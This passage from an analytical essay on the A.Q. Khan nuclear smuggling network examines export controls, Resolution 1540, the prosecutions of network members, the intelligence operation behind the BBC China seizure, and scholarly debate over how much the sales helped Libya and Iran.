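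A refusal achieves little if the buyer can place the same order in another country, as the Pakistani fertiliser company did when it bought its lathes from Japan. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) therefore tell one another about refusals. According to Albright and Hinderstein, as of 2005 they did not share approvals, and the IAEA did not routinely hear about refusals or approvals. A buyer who placed modest orders in several countries and got them all approved would not have stood out. GAO found a similar gap in the American rules for radioactive sources, where nobody added up category 3 purchases.

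After delivery, the exporting country can send someone to check that the goods are where they should be. This takes staff and usually the consent of the buyer's government, so most shipments never get such a visit.

The network could get around this process in several ways. If a part was not on the list, nobody had to apply for a licence. Officials assessed the wrong customer when the buyer on the form was a front company. Shipping through a free port, where goods can enter and leave with little customs inspection, made checks after delivery almost useless because the goods soon left again under new papers. Most of the items inspectors found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some more than once.

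A country's membership of the NSG could even help the network. South Africa and Turkey were members, so companies there could buy from other member countries with almost no checks on how they would use the goods. Exporting governments relied on the South African and Turkish authorities to enforce the rules at home, and those authorities did not enforce them well.

### Five rules and the failures behind them

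The NPT required safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing nuclear material, but did not specify which equipment that covered. A group of supplier countries, known as the Zangger Committee after its Swiss chairman, agreed on what to include and published the first trigger list in 1974.

The plutonium for India's nuclear test in May of that year came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. France, a major supplier, had not joined the NPT, so it was not on the committee. The main exporters, including France, began meeting separately and became the NSG. Their guidelines, published in 1978, also covered technology such as designs, and asked members to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. The group then held no full meeting until 1991, although Khan's network was buying from companies in member countries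 for most of that time.

The NSG started meeting again because of Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had equipped a secret weapons programme partly with industrial goods that were not on the trigger list. In 1992 the NSG adopted a second list, for dual-use goods such as certain machine tools and high-strength metals. Britain had run into the same problem with the Emerson inverters in 1978.

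However long a control list is, a buyer can get around it by ordering goods just below its technical limits. Many governments, including the United States, therefore added a catch-all clause, which requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are meant for a weapons programme or the government warns that they may be. In May 2004, three months after Khan's confession, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) decided that all its members should have such a clause.

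Malaysia's catch-all clause applies when an exporter knows, has reason to believe, or is told by the authorities that an unlisted item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The exporter must then notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting and wait for a decision. SCOPE's own knowledge would probably not have triggered such a clause, since the police concluded that its managers did not know the parts might contribute to such weapons. But the clause would have allowed the ministry to stop the shipments once a foreign intelligence service reported them, without having to show that the parts were on any list.

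The last of the five rules, Security Council Resolution 1540, dealt with countries outside the NSG. The United States had proposed it in September 2003, a month before the seizure of the BBC China, so the public scandal helped it to pass but did not inspire it. *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) summarises its demands. Every state must refuse to support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass and enforce laws against supplying or financing them. It must also control the weapons, related materials, and the funds and services that help them spread.

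Khan's customers were governments, so a law that banned only sales to terrorists would not have covered his sales. The duty to control the goods does cover a network like his, because it applies whoever the buyer is.

### How far states carry out Resolution 1540

By mid-2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted the report that Resolution 1540 requires, according to *Strengthening UNSCR 1540* (Kazmi, 2025). Submitting a report is easier than setting up a working licensing office. Kazmi, an arms control official in the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, acknowledges that the reports vary in depth and that some states lack the means to put their obligations into effective law. In 2024 and 2025, 24 states made 33 formal requests for help.

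When Kazmi wrote in December 2025, the UN committee that oversees the resolution had not adopted its programme of work for that year, largely because of procedural disputes, and its group of experts had unfilled posts. The form the committee uses to assess national laws dates from 2017.

The figure is much lower by a stricter measure, the index of countries' trade controls from the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's organisation. The Dispatch's *The Lasting Legacy of A.Q. Khan* (2021) reported that only 76 countries had adequate export control legislation in the 2021/22 index, and that enforcement was also deficient. The index reflects the institute's own view of what is adequate, and some countries will have improved since. Even so, the gap between 76 and 185 is so wide that the number of reports is not much of a guide to how many countries would seriously obstruct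 a smuggler.

### Dubai and Malaysia change their laws

The United Arab Emirates acted first. In August 2007 its president issued a law letting officials ban or restrict the import, export or re-export of any goods for reasons including national security and foreign policy, according to *UAE president issues law on commodities subject to import and export control* (2007) by WAM, the state news agency. The controls also apply in the free trade zones, and goods on the NSG's lists need official consent even when only passing through the country, according to *United Arab Emirates Export Control Information*, a guide from the US Commerce Department's BIS.

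The UAE has since added *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation*. Permits under the implementing rules also cover brokering, which was Tahir's line of work. The cabinet approved a new list of controlled goods in *Cabinet Resolution No. (156) of 2025 Regarding the Schedule of Goods*. The Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* credits the country with stopping more suspicious cargo since 2007, but warns that it keeps opening and expanding free trade zones, which smugglers have exploited before.

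Some of the trade moved elsewhere. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, reported that traffickers used Malaysian ports noticeably more after Dubai tightened its controls under foreign pressure.

Malaysia's cabinet agreed in October 2005 that the country's export rules were inadequate, but the lower house of parliament did not pass a new act until 5 April 2010, a week before a nuclear security summit in Washington. Albright and colleagues suspect that the prime minister wanted the act passed before he arrived there. The upper house passed it in May. The act covers goods in transit, requires brokers to register, and applies to offences committed abroad by people of any nationality. It also covers know-how, so reading a controlled document aloud over the telephone to someone in another country can count as an export.

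In slides for a 2024 industry conference, MITI described disrupting a "proliferation network" by applying the catch-all clause to the export of a 52-metre crew boat, the Safir Kish 4. The ministry listed intelligence sharing as its first step, so the case began with a tip rather than an exporter's application. In July 2025, MITI used the same clause to control exports of advanced AI chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* (2025).

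### What happened to the network's members

Gotthard Lerch, the German engineer who helped arrange the South African work for Libya, went on trial twice. His first trial, in Mannheim in 2006, collapsed because the court found that the government had withheld documents, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*. DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008) instead says the trial collapsed because the Swiss authorities had shredded bomb plans that the defence regarded as evidence. The earlier explanation is more convincing, since the Swiss government ordered the destruction only in November 2007.

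At the second trial Lerch pleaded guilty to breaking German export law, and in October 2008 a Stuttgart court sentenced him to five and a half years in prison. He was unlikely to go back to prison, according to US Consulate Frankfurt's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008), because he had already spent 22 months in custody, the judge took off a further year for delays in the case, and the rest became probation. He also had to pay €3.5 million, the court's estimate of his earnings. An earlier allegation had put them at about €28 million.

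In September 2007, Gerhard Wisser, who had hired the workshop in South Africa, received three years of correctional supervision, which DW (2007) described as house arrest, and suspended prison sentences totalling 18 years. The Arms Control Association's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* calls the suspended terms "an 18-year prison sentence", which makes the punishment sound much harsher than it was. The National Prosecuting Authority confiscated €2.8 million and 6 million rand from him and required him to cooperate with investigators. His engineer, Daniel Geiges, received a suspended 13-year sentence.

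A Dutch court convicted Henk Slebos in December 2005 of exporting goods to Pakistan without a licence between 1999 and 2002. *Key Khan network middleman convicted* (Slijper, 2005) lists graphite, bearings, pressure gauges, O-rings and an industrial chemical, all sent to an institute widely believed to buy for Khan's laboratory. Dawn reported a sentence of 12 months, with eight suspended. An appeals court raised it in January 2009 to 18 months, with six suspended. Stop Wapenhandel complained in *Sentence for key AQ Khan middleman marks decades of failed Dutch export* (2009) that the authorities had known about his dealings with Khan for some 30 years. Stop Wapenhandel is a campaign group, but the Dutch government's own files support it on this point.

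The two most important men were confined longer than any of these, and neither was tried. Malaysia held Tahir from May 2004 to June 2008 under its Internal Security Act, which allowed indefinite detention without charge. The home minister then said Tahir was no longer a threat, but kept him under police watch and did not let him leave the country.

Khan spent five years under house arrest after his pardon. On 6 February 2009 the Islamabad High Court declared him a "free citizen" in a one-page order, with a secret annex that both sides had asked the court not to publish, according to Dawn's *Court orders release of Dr A.Q. Khan* (2009). His lawyer claimed that the court had also cleared him of proliferation, according to The Irish Times' *Pakistan frees nuclear scientist*, but the published order did not clear him. Khan died in October 2021.

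### Why the sentences were light

Lerch's prosecutors needed evidence from many countries. They sent 15 requests for help, but only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia answered properly. Prosecutor Sigrid Hegmann told the American consulate that the United States and Britain were among those that replied in part or not at all. That was partly a choice, since both had helped South Africa prosecute Wisser a year earlier. South Africa's refusal hurt the case most, because the pipework was built there.

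Governments also had secrets to protect. Much of what they knew about the network came from informants and surveillance, and a defendant can ask to see the evidence against him. Withholding evidence can ruin a prosecution, as it did in Mannheim. In a separate Swiss case, the government destroyed the files, and a parliamentary report supported suspicions that it had done so under American pressure, according to the Arms Control Association's *Abdul Qadeer Khan Freed From House Arrest*.

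Germany's War Weapons Control Act allows up to 15 years in prison for serious offences, but the authorities could not prove that Lerch had knowingly worked for a weapons programme. The cover stories that had misled suppliers later helped the network's members in court.

Some of the network's business was not a crime where it took place. Malaysia had no law against exporting SCOPE's parts, which may be why it detained Tahir under a security law instead of charging him. Pakistan passed an export control act in September 2004 with prison terms of up to 14 years, but its foreign minister said it would not apply to past acts. Shi-chin Lin, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, found that Pakistan's earlier rules automatically exempted agencies under the defence ministry. Khan doesn't seem to have needed the exemption, because hardly anyone was supervising him.

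### Do export controls stop a network or only slow it down?

The strongest evidence that controls obstructed the network is its failure to supply Libya with rotors. The P-2's rotor is made of maraging steel, which is on the NSG's dual-use list, and the South African workshop could not get the steel it needed. SCOPE, by contrast, easily bought unlisted aluminium. This is what one would expect if the list was working, but rotors are also among the hardest parts to make, and the workshop might have failed even with the right steel.

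However, the network went on trading for more than two decades, and it found countries with weak or no export controls whenever it needed them. The move from Dubai to Malaysian ports suggests that traffickers still find such countries. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Libya could have assembled its plant in about four or five years if nobody had exposed the network, which implies that export controls alone would not have prevented Libya from building it.

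The record better supports the more modest claim that export controls raise prices, delay purchases and create evidence. Buyers have to pay front companies and middlemen, and when a licence is refused they have to look for another supplier. Investigators can later trace a false end-use statement, and prosecutors can charge it as an offence even if they can't prove a plot to build a bomb. Slebos, Lerch and Wisser were all convicted under export or non-proliferation laws.

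Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wanted to replace the voluntary supplier groups with a binding treaty on nuclear exports. Albright and Hinderstein agreed and suggested that an inspectorate, probably the IAEA, should verify what states declared about their trade. No such treaty exists, so each government still decides how closely to inspect shipments. It usually needs a reason to single out one crate among thousands, and in the Libyan case that reason came from intelligence.

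## How intelligence services found and ended the network

International inspectors were in Libya throughout the years it was buying from Khan. Libya's safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force in July 1980, and Libya declared two small research facilities at Tajura. The inspectors compared the nuclear material there with Libya's accounts but never learned of the centrifuges.

### Why the inspectors missed the programme

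Under a basic safeguards agreement, a state must report its imports of nuclear material and give the IAEA the design of any plant that will handle it. Libya reported neither the network's uranium deliveries nor the pilot plant where it began installing centrifuges in late 2000. Because the uranium never entered the books, inspectors had no gap between the books and the stock to investigate, unlike at Apollo.

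Inspectors also missed undeclared plutonium separation at Tajura, a site they did visit. According to the IAEA, Libya irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in the reactor there between 1984 and 1990 and processed some of them in the laboratory next door, separating a small amount of plutonium. The samples weighed only grams, so the plutonium was far from enough for a weapon.

By 1993 the IAEA's board had confirmed that the agency had a right and a duty to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct, but its inspectors had few means of doing so. Herman Nackaerts, then the agency's head of safeguards, said in July 2011 that the system had been "manifestly failing in its primary objective", citing Libya as one example. The Carnegie Endowment (2011), which quoted his speech, argued that more money and staff would not have changed what the agency did in Iran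 and North Korea.

The agency could adopt some improvements, such as satellite imagery and environmental sampling, under its existing powers. Others needed new legal authority, according to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, which has provided it since 1997 for states that accept the protocol. These states must describe their whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, along with their related research and their manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. The IAEA explains that inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 2 or 24 hours' notice and can collect environmental samples elsewhere.

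These powers might have exposed Libya's weapons programme. Libya says it used no nuclear material in its centrifuge tests, but some of its second-hand equipment carried traces of enriched uranium, which a swab could have picked up. Inspectors would still have needed a reason to request access to the building that held the equipment, and Libya agreed to apply the protocol only on 29 December 2003, ten days after giving up the programme. Even where the protocol applies, the IAEA cannot always rule out secret work. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

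On 10 March 2004, after Libya had confessed, the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its agreement. *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2004) forwarded the finding to the Security Council "for information purposes only".

### What the services knew, and when

American and British intelligence had known about Khan for much longer. The claim that the CIA was already watching him in 1975 rests on Ruud Lubbers's recollection. Publicly known American protests to supplier countries show that Washington was tracking Pakistan's purchases by the late 1970s. In the 1990s, British intelligence picked up occasional signs that Khan was discussing sales to other countries.

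George Tenet, who ran the CIA from 1997 to 2004, wrote in his memoir that the agency worked against the network throughout his tenure and that he often briefed only the president about it. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) relies heavily on that memoir and on interviews with nine former officials, some unnamed. Tobey is a former American non-proliferation official who published the article in the CIA's own journal, so the account is well informed but not independent.

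The record is firmer from 2000, because both governments have published official findings and inspectors later saw what Libya had bought. In *Case Study* (2005), a US presidential commission found that before 1999 American analysts had regarded Libya as an "inept bungler" that was unlikely to build a working weapon. By 2000 they had learned that Khan's network was supplying Libya with centrifuge equipment. In 1999 they had estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015, but in 2001 they changed the date to 2007.

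Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, was following the same trade. The table compares its conclusions with what the IAEA later established about deliveries to Libya.

| Year | What the British committee had concluded | What Libya received |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | April: a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya, was getting enrichment equipment, and evidence linked this to Khan. September: the network was expanding to mass-produce parts | September: two sample L-2 centrifuges and the first uranium hexafluoride |
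| 2001 | The committee continued to track Khan | February: more uranium hexafluoride. Late in the year: a precision machine workshop |
| 2002 | March: Khan was operating through Dubai and had production facilities in Malaysia. July: his network was central to Libya's weapons programme | Early in the year, or late in 2001: documents on making a nuclear weapon. December: the first large deliveries of L-2 parts |
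| 2003 | January: Libya's possible progress was a particular concern | More L-2 parts, until the seizure in October |

Tenet said in 2004 that spies had penetrated the network "through a series of daring operations over several years". RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from a British defence think tank, says that Western services had moles inside it by the time of the seizure. The American commission withheld the details because they were classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much the services learned from informants and how much from intercepted messages or stolen files.

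### Five containers at Taranto

The fourth shipment from the SCOPE factory in Malaysia exposed the network. It went to Dubai, where it was loaded onto the BBC China, bound for Tripoli. An American satellite followed the ship through the Suez Canal, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the Italian coast guard intercepted it at American request. With Germany's consent, the ship put in at Taranto, in southern Italy, on 4 October 2003 (Tobey gives 3 October).

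In one account cited by RUSI, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload. American military trucks then took five containers to a guarded warehouse. The shipping papers listed the contents as "used machine parts", but the wooden boxes inside had the Malaysian factory's stamp on them.

Those papers alone would have given a customs officer little reason to open the five containers. If the account is right, the officials at Taranto already knew which containers to look for.

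The United States had begun pressing Pakistan shortly before. On 25 September, Tenet met President Musharraf in a New York hotel and showed him drawings that should have been locked in a vault in Islamabad. This account comes from memoirs, but Musharraf called the meeting one of his most embarrassing moments as president in his own, and he had no obvious reason to invent that. An American envoy brought him more evidence on 6 October. Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004.

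### The Proliferation Security Initiative

The interception depended on German and Italian cooperation. In May 2003 President Bush had announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments promise to help stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. They agree in advance whom to call and who can approve an interception, and they practise together. According to Tobey, American officials had often tracked illicit cargo before then but failed to stop it, because the goods moved faster than diplomats could arrange an interception.

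The initiative is voluntary and gives governments no new legal powers. On the high seas, a ship is generally under the jurisdiction of only the country whose flag it flies, so another country's navy usually needs that country's permission to board. In port, officials can apply their own country's laws if those laws cover the cargo. The BBC China was a favourable case because Germany agreed and Italy could inspect the cargo in an Italian port. A ship sailing straight to Libya under the flag of an uncooperative country would have been much harder to stop.

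Condoleezza Rice, then Bush's national security adviser, presented the seizure as proof that the initiative worked. Tenet wrote that the seizure had "almost nothing to do with that program". Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who negotiated with Libya, credited the initiative with getting the ship into harbour. Tobey thinks that governments would almost certainly have caught the ship anyway, but that the initiative made this easier. That seems about right, since the initiative was only a few months old and both countries could have helped without it.

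### What moved Libya

Libya began the talks about seven months before the seizure. In March 2003, as the Iraq war was starting, the Libyan leader's son Saif al-Islam Qaddafi and Libya's foreign intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, approached MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. They said they wanted to "clear the air" about weapons.

Some American officials thought Libya was afraid of being attacked. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, told The Washington Times (2004) that Muammar Qaddafi had decided to "come clean" once Bush made Qaddafi's position dangerous. Robert Joseph, the White House official who led the final American negotiations, sensed that the capture of Saddam Hussein on 13 December had deeply troubled the Libyans he met three days later.

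But Qaddafi had wanted to end his isolation for years. Martin Indyk, a diplomat in the Clinton administration, wrote in 2004 that Libya had offered to give up its weapons programmes in secret talks in 1999. Libya needed foreign investment, especially in its decaying oil industry, which American sanctions discouraged. It is hard to know how serious the 1999 offer was, because the following year Libya received uranium and sample centrifuges from Khan and then ordered thousands more centrifuges.

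The effect of the seizure is clearest from the dates of the negotiations. Kappes met the Libyans in April, May and August 2003, and Qaddafi in September, without getting an agreement on inspections. On 7 October a British officer told the Libyans about the BBC China. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment, and they let in an American and British technical team, which arrived on 19 October.

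The Washington Times reported that a CIA and MI6 visit took place before the seizure, which would weaken this argument, but that visit may have been Kappes's September meeting. In Tobey's fuller chronology, the technical experts arrived only after the seizure.

After the seizure, Libya still withheld much of its nuclear work from the October team. In late November Kappes and his British colleague confronted Libya with more evidence, and in December it admitted to the weapons programme. On 18 December Tony Blair telephoned Qaddafi to ask for a clear public statement, and Libya made one the next day.

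Sanctions and the fear of war had given Libya reasons to negotiate, but the intelligence services knew enough to make it difficult for Libya to reach a deal and keep the programme. The American commission's description of the seizure as a "critical factor" fits these dates well. The commission's *Case Study* also suggests that Libya's slow progress towards a weapon may have influenced Qaddafi's decision to give up the programme.

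### Did the services wait too long?

Both governments knew by 2000 that the network was supplying a country they believed to be Libya, but they waited until October 2003 to seize the shipment. Tenet argued in his memoir that acting on the first evidence would have removed a few people and let the rest rebuild, whereas waiting would make it possible to bring down the network "both root and branch". British officials delayed for similar reasons, and to learn about the nuclear programmes of Khan's other customers.

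This argument has some merit. Pakistanis revered Khan, and Musharraf could have dismissed fragments of intelligence more easily than copies of his own country's drawings. The network was also a loose group of businessmen in several countries, so some could have carried on after one arrest.

Critics object that the sales continued while the intelligence services watched. In *Fallout*, Collins and Frantz accuse the CIA of having "turned a dismissive eye" for more than 25 years. Tobey writes that the agency tried to watch Khan so closely that he could pose little danger, but this is hard to reconcile with what Libya received during that time. The United States could remove the machines afterwards, but nobody could be certain of recovering every copy of the weapon documents.

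In March 2004, the American and British team shipped 38 tons of maraging steel out of Libya. This was the rotor metal that the South African workshop had been unable to buy locally. It is not clear when Libya acquired the steel. Its presence there weakens the case that export controls would have kept Libya from making rotors, although Libya would still have had to learn to shape them.

Given the intelligence available at the time, waiting was also riskier than it looks in hindsight. American analysts estimated that Libya could have a weapon by 2007, only about four years after the services acted. According to *Case Study*, that date was unrealistic because analysts had often assumed that buying equipment meant being able to use it.

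The complaint is strongest for the years before 2000. Iran made its known purchases from the network in 1987 and the mid-1990s, so acting in 2000 could not have prevented them. Western governments had known about Khan's buying since the 1970s, and earlier pressure on his European suppliers might have left him with less to sell. Waiting worked in Libya largely because Qaddafi gave up the equipment. If he had refused, the services would have stopped one shipment after letting several others through.

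Officials could stop some shipments without arresting everyone involved. British customs and European partners intercepted some other goods meant for Libya. Each interception risked warning the network that it was being watched, but it also kept parts from the buyer. RUSI points out that the BBC China seizure also gave the two governments physical evidence they could show without revealing all their sources.

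### The Tinner family

Intelligence services that wait before acting against a network usually need informants inside it, who may have to keep working for it. Urs Tinner, the Swiss engineer who oversaw production at SCOPE, appears to have been an informant. In January 2009 he said publicly that he had helped to end Libya's nuclear programme, and press reports have linked him and his family to the CIA. Neither Tobey nor the American commission names any informants.

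The Malaysian police treated Tinner's removal of drawings and computer files from SCOPE as an attempt to hide what he had done, but he could also have been gathering evidence for the CIA. If he was already helping the agency while he worked there, that may partly explain why it knew so much about the shipment. It would also mean that a CIA source was supervising the manufacture of centrifuge parts for Libya.

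Urs was arrested in October 2004 and spent about four years in custody, and his brother Marco spent about three. In May 2008 the Swiss president, Pascal Couchepin, announced that the government had shredded the files in their case, thought to number about 30,000 documents. He said this was to keep them from terrorists or an unauthorised state. That was a real danger, because the network's computers held information about nuclear weapons. But Dick Marty, a Swiss senator, pointed out that the government could have kept the files secret. Shredding them also destroyed evidence that might have shown what the family did for the CIA.

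In September 2012 a Swiss court sentenced Urs to 50 months in prison and Marco to 41 months, which both had already served in custody. Their father, Friedrich, received a suspended sentence of 24 months. Leniency may have been reasonable in return for information that helped expose the network. Without the files, however, outsiders will find it much harder to judge whether the CIA could have stopped the deliveries sooner, or whether the brothers were punished too lightly for what they made.

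### What the services learned late

Intelligence services deserve most of the credit for stopping the network, though they share it with export control in Step 3 of the Khan argument. They could follow Khan and Tahir through several countries even though neither man had applied for a licence. A nuclear regulator in Malaysia or South Africa could have inspected a workshop in its own country, but it could not have watched Khan's dealings in Dubai or confronted Musharraf with stolen drawings. The services still needed Italian officials to hold the cargo and Malaysian police to question Tahir.

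The intelligence services also left open the question of where Libya's uranium hexafluoride came from. In November 2003, American and British intelligence officials told the Malaysian police that it had come from Pakistan, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*. The association later reported that the IAEA had uncorroborated information pointing to North Korea. After Qaddafi fell in 2011, the new Libyan government found several hundred chemical munitions that he had hidden from the American and British teams.

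The largest known gap was in South Africa. Tahir had kept quiet about the Tradefin workshop, and American investigators learned of it only from the lathe they found in Libya and the machine's import and export records. In December 2003 they asked South Africa to investigate, but local police at first found evidence only of the lathe.

Their questions alarmed Gerhard Wisser, who urged Johan Meyer, Tradefin's owner, to melt down the equipment and burn the drawings. Meyer was reluctant to destroy his client's property, and his lawyer said he considered it "a work of art". When the police raided the workshop on 1 September 2004, nearly eleven months after the seizure at Taranto, they found the system still in its shipping containers, along with five trunks of designs, manuals and photographs.

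## How much the buyers gained from what they bought

The Khan network's customers received a good deal of equipment before governments shut the network down, and the strength of the Khan argument depends on how much that equipment helped them. If the sales brought three governments close to a bomb, licensing missed something very serious. The harm was smaller if the buyers could have managed without Khan, or could not use what he sold them. Scholars disagree about how much the sales helped.

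### Kroenig's twelve assisted states

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues that foreign help makes a country much more likely to build a bomb. A supplier can provide a design that already works, spare the buyer much of the trial and error, cut the cost, and let a programme advance far before other governments notice.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) recorded which states received "sensitive" nuclear assistance between 1945 and 2000. He counted help with designing or building a weapon, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help with a plant that could make such material, but not power reactors, research reactors or scientific exchanges. Twelve states received sensitive assistance, from China in 1958 to Libya and North Korea in 1997. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had acquired the bomb by 2000, as had six of the other 144 or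 so states in his data.

Assisted states might also have been richer or in more danger than the rest. Kroenig therefore used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state without the bomb will acquire it in a given year. After adjusting for wealth, industry, rivals, allies and other factors, he found that assistance raised this chance by 711%, to about eight times the chance without it. States that want a bomb are also more likely to seek help, so he repeated the test on only the 18 states that had weapons programmes. Among them, assistance raised the chance by 338%, to more than four times the chance without it.

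He then matched assisted states with unassisted ones that were similar on the same factors, and the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200%. The main result also held when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan from the data one at a time.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because only nine states acquired the bomb in the whole period. Among states with weapons programmes, Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95% range in which those that received help were between about 1.1 and 17 times as likely to acquire the bomb as those that didn't. He also presents Egypt as a country that failed because nobody would help it, but his own list includes French help to Egypt with plutonium separation in 1980.

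His result is harder still to apply to Khan. France built Israel a reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona and trained its scientists. The Soviet Union trained Chinese technicians, and Chinese technicians later stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully working. In each case a government sent experts along with the equipment. Khan's three customers are on the list too, but none had a bomb by 2000, so they appear in the data as assisted states that had not succeeded. Pakistan is listed because of French and Chinese help, so the designs Khan took from Urenco do not count as assistance. The study is good evidence that one government can help another get the bomb, but much weaker evidence about theft and smuggling.

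### The skill that drawings leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill learned by practice that drawings and manuals do not convey. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who contrast it with explicit knowledge, the kind that people can write down, store and copy. A drawing gives the size of a centrifuge part, but it may not explain why the designer chose that size or how far a workshop can depart from it. Kroenig himself notes that inexperienced engineers often struggle to keep the spinning cylinders from crashing. (A stolen AI model may demand much less of this kind of skill from the thief.)

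Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, thinks this is why Khan's customers got so little for their money. In *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), he concluded that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been unable to shorten their programmes significantly. He went further in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, arguing that the spread of Khan's centrifuges had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

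His argument starts with the design Khan stole. Urenco had already abandoned it, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. Pakistan dropped the simpler centrifuge it had been developing in favour of Khan's, and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to suit. Libya and Iran received the same difficult design, along with used and broken parts, but without the original designers' experience. Khan said the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had an obvious interest in playing down the harm he had done, but the Libyan official who turned him away in 1984 had said much the same.

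Montgomery also argues that buying from Khan exposed the buyers. They all used the same parts, so a government that knew what one customer was ordering knew what to look for elsewhere. When the network collapsed, investigators learned about its customers' programmes as well as Pakistan's. According to Montgomery, this knowledge later helped sabotage Iran's enrichment plant, including with the computer virus Stuxnet.

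Montgomery has strong evidence that the goods were poor and that the sales could be traced. The claim that the purchases slowed the buyers down needs more support, because it assumes that the buyers would otherwise have built something better, or built it sooner.

### Kemp's simple centrifuges

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, offers evidence for that assumption. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and once-secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, the study covered 21 programmes, and Kemp's team interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including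 Pakistan and Iran. He found that today's controls would not have stopped these programmes.

Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported that 14 countries had succeeded with a minimum of people and technology. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counted 13 that succeeded without outside help. The two figures may measure slightly different things, but on either count most of the countries succeeded without a supplier like Khan. Some of the teams were tiny. Australia's had at most six researchers working on the centrifuge in its first three years.

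Kemp estimated that unaided programmes took an average of two years to develop a simple machine, compared with six for the design that Pakistan eventually used. This comparison depends on what counts as finished. Khan's plant first enriched uranium less than two and a half years after he left the Netherlands, so Kemp's six years probably end at a more demanding milestone, such as a design that worked reliably. If the two years for simple machines end at a first success, the stolen design delayed Pakistan by much less than the four-year difference between the estimates.

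The sample is also limited to countries that tried. It includes Italy and Sweden, which had plenty of good engineers. A government that doubted its own engineers might never have started. Few programmes have left reliable figures for staff and budgets, so it is hard to tell whether a country finished quickly because the technology was easy or because it put in a lot of effort.

American officials had foreseen some of this. The National Security Archive (2012) published a report more than 50 years old in which Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, judged that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. Officials at the time still expected a country building one to face complex technical problems.

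The opposite view was common before Kemp's article. Albright (2001) wrote in *Preventing Illegal Exports* that few states seeking nuclear weapons had been able to do without foreign equipment, materials and technology. Both could be right, because a government capable of building a simple centrifuge may still prefer to buy a better one, especially if a seller tells it that buying will be quicker.

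Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agreed with Kemp. He stressed that Kemp did not want to abolish controls, since they force a state to develop the technology itself and spend time fixing what goes wrong. They can also keep high-performance centrifuges out of its reach.

### Libya

Libya first tried to build centrifuges without Khan. A foreign expert helped its technicians from the early 1980s, but they still had no working machine when he left in 1992, according to the IAEA. Libya got further with the network's goods. Ready-made L-1 centrifuges arrived in 1997, and by October 2000 the Libyans had successfully tested one. They then started to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons.

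Libya took about three years to get from a delivery of assembled machines to one successful test, which suggests that it lacked more than equipment. In her 2016 book *Unclear Physics*, which compares Libya with Iraq, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Muammar Qaddafi and Saddam Hussein had both weakened their countries' institutions to protect their own power. This left Saddam and Qaddafi, whose state was the weaker of the two, badly placed to plan or supervise something as complicated as a nuclear weapons programme.

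The IAEA's findings fit her account. Libya changed the government bodies responsible for the programme several times between 1986 and 2003, and blamed these reorganisations for the loss of records from the 1980s and early 1990s. In 1986 it bought a modular plant for processing uranium, assembled part of it and never operated it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists institutions able to manage a large construction project among the requirements for a bomb, alongside uranium and physicists. Kemp also makes an exception for Libya, and possibly Iraq. He told MIT News that such states are limited by their own politics and bureaucracy, and that technology controls can make those problems worse.

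The BBC China seizure interrupted the largest order, so Libya's failure is not a fair test of what the network could do. But even a finished plant would have given Libya only the material for a weapon. The IAEA concluded in 2008 that the country could not design or make the parts of one.

### Iran

Iran had more engineers than Libya and continued its programme for much longer. It first bought from the network in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade until April 2006. It recognised that the P-1 was a poor design, Montgomery writes, but could not test its first centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. Still, by 2014 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, according to Jenkins.

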